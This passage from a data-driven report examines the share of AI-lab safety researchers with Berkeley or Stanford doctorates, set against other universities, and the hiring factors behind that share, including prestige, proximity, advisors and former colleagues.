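Even if every degree were public, the share of alumni would depend on which authors are counted. Wang and colleagues posted their paper in June 2025 with nine authors, two of them known alumni, for a confirmed share of 22 percent. Both alumni were among the six core contributors, so the confirmed share in that group is 33 percent. The version presented at a conference in 2026 added two authors, Jeffrey Wang and Achyuta Rajaram, which lowered the overall share to 18 percent. It also listed Alex Makelov and Dan Mossing as Aleksandar and Daniel, so a program that matched names exactly across the two versions would count each of them twice.

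The Google DeepMind list includes Vladimir Mikulik, who, according to Shah and colleagues, did the work before he left the lab. It also includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who counts as a member of the safety team under some definitions but not others. The list makes up 60 percent of the combined total, so the total reflects Google DeepMind more than the other two labs.

The papers also came out over 13 months, so they don't describe the teams at any single date.

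A second list for OpenAI, MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, tentatively names 18 people who might mentor MATS fellows. Only two of them, or 11 percent, are known to have trained at Berkeley or Stanford, half the confirmed share on OpenAI's paper. They are Dupré la Tour and Micah Carroll, who works on overseeing AI systems and is on leave from his Berkeley PhD. CHAI's directory still lists Carroll as a student, so a search of university pages alone would have missed that he works at OpenAI. Other mentors have doctorates from Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Princeton and Sussex.

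Dupré la Tour is the only person on both OpenAI lists, which suggests that each list misses most of the team. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next. If both lists were random draws from one unchanging team, its size would be roughly the product of the lists' lengths divided by the number of shared names, which is 9 × 18 / 1, or 162 people. A second shared name would have halved that to 81, so one is far too few for a reliable estimate. The lists also aren't random, because one comes from an interpretability project and the other from people willing to mentor.

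Filling the gaps with people who turn up in other searches would bias the estimate. Toyer and Akshay Jagadeesh are on none of the lists. Jagadeesh has a Stanford doctorate and does safety research at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Akshay Jagadeesh*. Adding both to the OpenAI paper's nine authors would raise the confirmed share from 22 to 36 percent, but only because the search was for people from Berkeley and Stanford and left out their colleagues from Toronto or Michigan.

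## Berkeley and Stanford compared with other universities

Berkeley and Stanford award many doctorates, so some of their alumni would be on safety teams even if the labs hired at random. The two universities stand out only if they supply more people than expected for their size, and more than rivals such as MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The published rankings of universities cover whole companies, mostly OpenAI, and none seems to exist for safety teams.

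### Rankings of where lab employees studied

Mortensen (2024) gives the most detailed ranking, in a post for the software company SEO.ai. The post uses LinkedIn's job categories, so the data probably come from LinkedIn. *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (Sánchez Baquedano, 2025) uses data from the company Harmonic. Briefly's *New ranking* summarizes a Business Insider story about a chart based on online professional profiles. Electronic Specifier's *Location rather than prestige driving big tech hiring* covers a study by Resume Genius, which makes a résumé builder.

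| Source | Date | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortensen | December 2024 | Probably LinkedIn | OpenAI: Stanford 192 employees, Berkeley 167, MIT 107, Carnegie Mellon 89, Harvard 71 |
| Sánchez Baquedano | October 2025 | Harmonic | OpenAI: Stanford and the University of California lead, and the top ten are all American |
| Briefly | Undated | Profiles tracked by workforce.ai | OpenAI: Stanford by a wide margin, then Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon |
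| Electronic Specifier | Undated | LinkedIn | OpenAI and Anthropic: Stanford, Berkeley, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard account for a large share |

The rankings broadly agree but differ in the details, and most of them draw on the same kind of online profile and so share its errors. Mortensen puts Oxford tenth, with 40 employees, which conflicts with an all-American top ten. "University of California" may combine several campuses. In Mortensen's figures, Berkeley and UCLA together have 229 employees, more than Stanford.

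Mortensen's percentages probably overstate the universities' importance. He gives Stanford 13.0 percent and Berkeley 11.3 percent, which implies a total of about 1,480 people, but his figures for job categories imply a staff of about 3,500. The difference is probably people with no university on their profile. If so, the confirmed shares of all staff are only 5.5 percent for Stanford and 4.8 percent for Berkeley.

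These rankings all include every employee and every degree, so they can't replace a count of safety researchers with doctorates. A marketing manager with a Stanford bachelor's degree counts as much as an alignment researcher with a Stanford doctorate. Mortensen's figures include 87 people in marketing and 91 in administration. None of the rankings separates Google DeepMind from the rest of Google.

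Which university leads among Anthropic's seven founders also depends on which qualifications are counted. VnExpress' *Nền tảng học vấn của 7 tỷ phú sáng lập Anthropic* (2026) traces most of them to leading universities such as Stanford, Harvard and MIT. Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026) says three of them have doctorates. No university leads by doctorates alone, but Stanford leads if either bachelor's degrees or postdocs count, because Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan each did a bachelor's degree and a postdoc there.

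### Other universities with alumni on safety teams

The people below finished doctorates at other universities and have worked on safety at one of the three labs.

| University | Researcher | Advisor | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian National University | Jan Leike | Marcus Hutter | DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Australian National University | Tom Everitt | Unconfirmed | DeepMind |
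| Carnegie Mellon | Anca Dragan | Unconfirmed | Head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, 2024 |
| Harvard | Jared Kaplan | Nima Arkani-Hamed | Led Anthropic's first alignment project, 2021 |
| Harvard | Victoria Krakovna | Unconfirmed | DeepMind |
| New York University | Deep Ganguli | Unconfirmed | Leads Societal Impacts at Anthropic, a borderline case |
| Oregon State | Alex Turner | Unconfirmed | Google DeepMind, after a Berkeley postdoc |
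| Princeton | Dario Amodei | Unconfirmed | OpenAI's safety team, 2017 |
| Toronto | Ilya Sutskever | Geoffrey Hinton | Co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 |

The Daily Princetonian's *‘Very sharp, very ambitious’* (2026) dates Amodei's physics doctorate to 2011. Several of the others also trained outside AI safety. The Australian National University has two people in the table, as many as Harvard, although it is not among the top places in any of the rankings.

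No one on these safety teams is confirmed to have a doctorate from MIT, Oxford, Cambridge or ETH Zurich, though these universities are often mentioned as sources of researchers too. Tom Brown's MIT degree is a master's, and Neel Nanda studied mathematics at Cambridge but has no doctorate listed. Oxford and Cambridge have very likely supplied a good number of people to Google DeepMind, since the lab began in London. However, some early members of its safety group came from farther away, including Leike and Everitt from Canberra and Krakovna from Harvard, where she did a doctorate in statistics.

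Some important safety researchers can't be counted toward any university. Chris Olah, who started Anthropic's interpretability work, has no degree. The labs also run fellowships and residencies that don't require a doctorate, and OpenAI's residency pays participants enough to be in the top 5 percent of American earners, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025).

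### Adjusting for size

To adjust for size, divide a university's share of safety staff by its share of doctorates:

representation = share of safety staff / share of doctorates

A university that awards 2 percent of doctorates and supplies 6 percent of safety staff has a representation of 3. A value of 1 means that a university's share of safety staff equals its share of doctorates.

The three recent safety papers have 50 authors, who can serve as a proxy for safety staff. Three of the 50 finished doctorates at Berkeley or Stanford, Olivia Watkins may have finished one at Berkeley, and the backgrounds of another 40 are unknown. The two universities' combined share is therefore between 6 and 88 percent.

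Two published counts of doctorates can be compared with this. American universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, including 44 at Berkeley and 55 at Stanford, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Top 20 doctorate-granting institutions ranked by total number of research doctorate recipients*. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) covers 1,757 people who wrote AI-related dissertations at 20 leading American universities and graduated between 2014 and 2018. Of these, 154 were at Berkeley and 193 at Stanford.

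| Comparison group | Berkeley and Stanford's share of doctorates | Lowest representation | Highest representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US computer science doctorates, 2024 | 3.8 percent | 1.6 | 23 |
| AI doctorates at 20 leading universities, 2014 to 2018 | 19.7 percent | 0.3 | 4.5 |

Compared with American computer science as a whole, the two universities are overrepresented even if none of the 40 unknowns studied at either. But in that case the difference could easily be luck. If each author had a 3.8 percent chance of being an alumnus, a list of 50 would include three or more alumni about 30 percent of the time.

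Berkeley and Stanford may or may not be overrepresented compared with other leading AI programs. If a full check found that 20 percent of the authors had finished doctorates at Berkeley or Stanford, that would be about five times the two universities' share of computer science doctorates, but almost exactly their share of AI doctorates at leading universities. Most of their apparent advantage would then come from training so many AI researchers.

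The order of two universities can also depend on which count of doctorates is used. Of the 50 authors, Shah and Emmons finished doctorates at Berkeley, and Dragan finished one at Carnegie Mellon. Fry and Glennon's sample includes 154 AI doctorates from Berkeley and 53 from Carnegie Mellon, so Berkeley has 1.3 of these authors per 100 doctorates and Carnegie Mellon has 1.9. The 2024 computer science totals are 44 for Berkeley and 77 for Carnegie Mellon, which gives Berkeley 4.5 per 100 and Carnegie Mellon 1.3.

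Both counts are imperfect. The sample includes only people with a public career history and a known advisor, and its 53 AI doctorates in five years is surely too low for a university that awarded 77 in computer science in 2024 alone. The computer science totals leave out AI doctorates from other departments. Only 406 of the sample's 1,757 dissertations came from computer science departments, while 782 came from engineering. The years don't match either, because Shah finished in 2020. With so few people, one more Carnegie Mellon graduate among the 50 authors would double that university's rate.

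The numbers are much larger for OpenAI as a whole. The next table divides Mortensen's counts by the 2024 computer science doctorates.

| University | OpenAI employees, 2024 | Computer science doctorates, 2024 | Employees per doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 167 | 44 | 3.8 |
| Stanford | 192 | 55 | 3.5 |
| UCLA | 62 | 44 | 1.4 |
| MIT | 107 | 85 | 1.3 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 89 | 77 | 1.2 |
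| Princeton | 34 | 35 | 1.0 |
| Washington | 42 | 44 | 1.0 |
| Illinois | 33 | 80 | 0.4 |

Berkeley and Stanford have about three times as many OpenAI employees per doctorate as MIT or Carnegie Mellon, so the size of their doctoral programs doesn't explain their lead. This measure is crude because it includes employees with any degree, and Berkeley has several times as many undergraduates as MIT.

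### Prestige and the move from universities to industry

Berkeley and Stanford may lead because companies generally recruit from prestigious universities. Industry has absorbed most of the growth in AI doctorates. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that the number of new AI PhDs in North America going into academia stayed roughly level through the 2010s.

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) reconstructed researchers' careers from the affiliations on about 786,000 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020. Of the moves researchers made out of the five highest-ranked institutions, 25 percent were into industry, and the share was generally lower for lower-ranked institutions. Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Princeton and MIT were among the main sources of moves into industry. The ranking was based on research in the natural sciences, so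 it is only a rough measure of prestige in AI.

They also estimated how each researcher's characteristics affected the chance of leaving for industry in a given year. Going from the bottom to the top of the citation ranking raised that chance by about 78 percent, with other factors held constant. Working on deep learning raised it by about 19 percent. The model didn't include university rank. Companies may want researchers with highly cited papers, who are concentrated at prestigious universities, and care less about the university's name.

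*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a later study of the past decade, also found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave.

Given these studies, it's unsurprising that many people at the labs come from Berkeley and Stanford. But the studies don't explain why OpenAI has so many more people from those two universities than from MIT, which is at least as prestigious in computer science.

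The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* has better data on jobs than the studies based on papers, but its data end in 2021. By then, 3.4 percent of academic AI researchers were moving to industry each year, up from 2.2 percent around 2010. Among researchers under 40, the growth after 2017 was entirely in moves to companies that were more than 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. That growth therefore doesn't include moves to OpenAI or Anthropic, which were both too young.

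Academics continued to move to industry in 2026. The professors on The Information's list of departures came from several universities, and 张 mentions Bo Li of Illinois, who went to Meta in July. But a list of names can't show whether prestigious universities still lose people at a higher rate than others.

### Distance, advisors and former colleagues

Berkeley is close to two of the labs, is prestigious, has professors who took up safety early, and is well connected to people who already work at the labs. Any of these advantages could help explain how many of its PhDs and postdocs join the safety teams, but their effects can't be separated using Berkeley's numbers alone. Comparisons with universities that have only some of these advantages are more informative.

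The idea that companies hire more from nearby universities has decent support. In the Resume Genius study, 1.41 percent of University of Washington alumni had worked at Microsoft, which is based nearby, compared with 0.34 percent of Stanford alumni. The study's percentages are of all alumni, including lawyers and historians, so they favor universities where a large share of students study technical subjects. This weakens what looks like a strong counterexample, Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, whose alumni were more likely than Stanford's to have worked at Google (2.62 versus 1.18 percent), Apple, Meta and Nvidia.

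OpenAI's numbers fit an explanation based on distance better. UCLA is in the same state as OpenAI but hundreds of miles away, and it has about as many OpenAI employees per doctorate as MIT. The early safety teams also fit this explanation. Both members of OpenAI's team in 2017 were alumni of Berkeley or Stanford, while none of the eight authors from DeepMind's early team in London is known to be.

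The best evidence that advisors matter comes from Australia. Canberra is far from every lab, but Leike studied there under Hutter, who worked on the theory of very general learning programs. Everitt was a student at the same university. Personal contacts may also have helped, since Everitt had written a paper with Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

An advisor's subject may affect which team a student joins more than whether the student joins a lab. Just over a quarter of CHAI's former doctoral students went to these labs, as did just over a quarter of those advised by Chelsea Finn, who works mainly on robotics and machine learning. Only CHAI's directory lists any of these former students on safety teams. But students choose their advisors, so those who went to CHAI may already have wanted safety jobs.

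Fry and Glennon found that students whose advisors wrote more papers with people in industry were more likely to do an industry internship. After accounting for differences such as publications and university, they also found that students who did an internship were 22 percentage points more likely to take a first job in industry. In interviews, people from top computer science departments said that formal recruiting programs gave students access to internships regardless of their advisor. If that is typical, a well-connected advisor may matter less at Berkeley or Stanford than at a university without such programs. But Fry and Glennon interviewed only five people, and their list of top AI employers includes Google but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

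Hiring through former colleagues is the clearest explanation for Anthropic, whose founders all came from OpenAI. It also partly explains Toronto's place in the table. When Hinton moved to Google in 2013, he took two of his graduate students with him, including Sutskever, who later helped found OpenAI. Similarly, Abbeel's students followed him to OpenAI.

Companies now recruit heavily from one another. About a quarter of OpenAI's hires came from Google, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*. Pasricha, in *Google Is the Training Ground for Other AI Companies*, found that Google appeared repeatedly in the work histories of leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost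 11 to 1.

Having worked for the same employer doesn't prove that a friend introduced someone to a lab, since any lab would want people who had already trained large models. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that, with other factors held constant, researchers with more co-authors in industry were slightly less likely to move to industry themselves. That result is uncertain because people with many industry co-authors also tended to have many co-authors overall, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

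Distance and prestige probably explain most of the company-wide pattern. For safety teams, early advisors and former colleagues seem to matter more, because the teams were small enough for one professor or one group of friends to change their make-up.

### Changes as the teams grew

SignalFire's *Hire from these 9 AI-vy League companies, not Ivy League schools* (2024) reports that the share of new hires at AI companies who had a doctorate or came from a top university fell significantly from a peak in 2015. SignalFire, an investor that helps startups recruit, gives no exact figures. A fall is still plausible, because companies were hiring far more people than a few universities could train. OpenAI alone grew from about 1,000 employees to more than 4,000 after ChatGPT became popular. Nearly half of the people it hired in the last three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft.

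OpenAI's safety staff also now come from a wider range of universities. Both members of the 2017 team came from Berkeley and Stanford, but of the 18 people MATS lists as possible OpenAI mentors, only two are known alumni of either university, and at least four of the others trained elsewhere.

Google DeepMind may have moved in the opposite direction. Its early safety paper had no known Berkeley alumni, while its 2025 paper had three. By then, Shah and Dragan, both from Berkeley, were leading its safety work.
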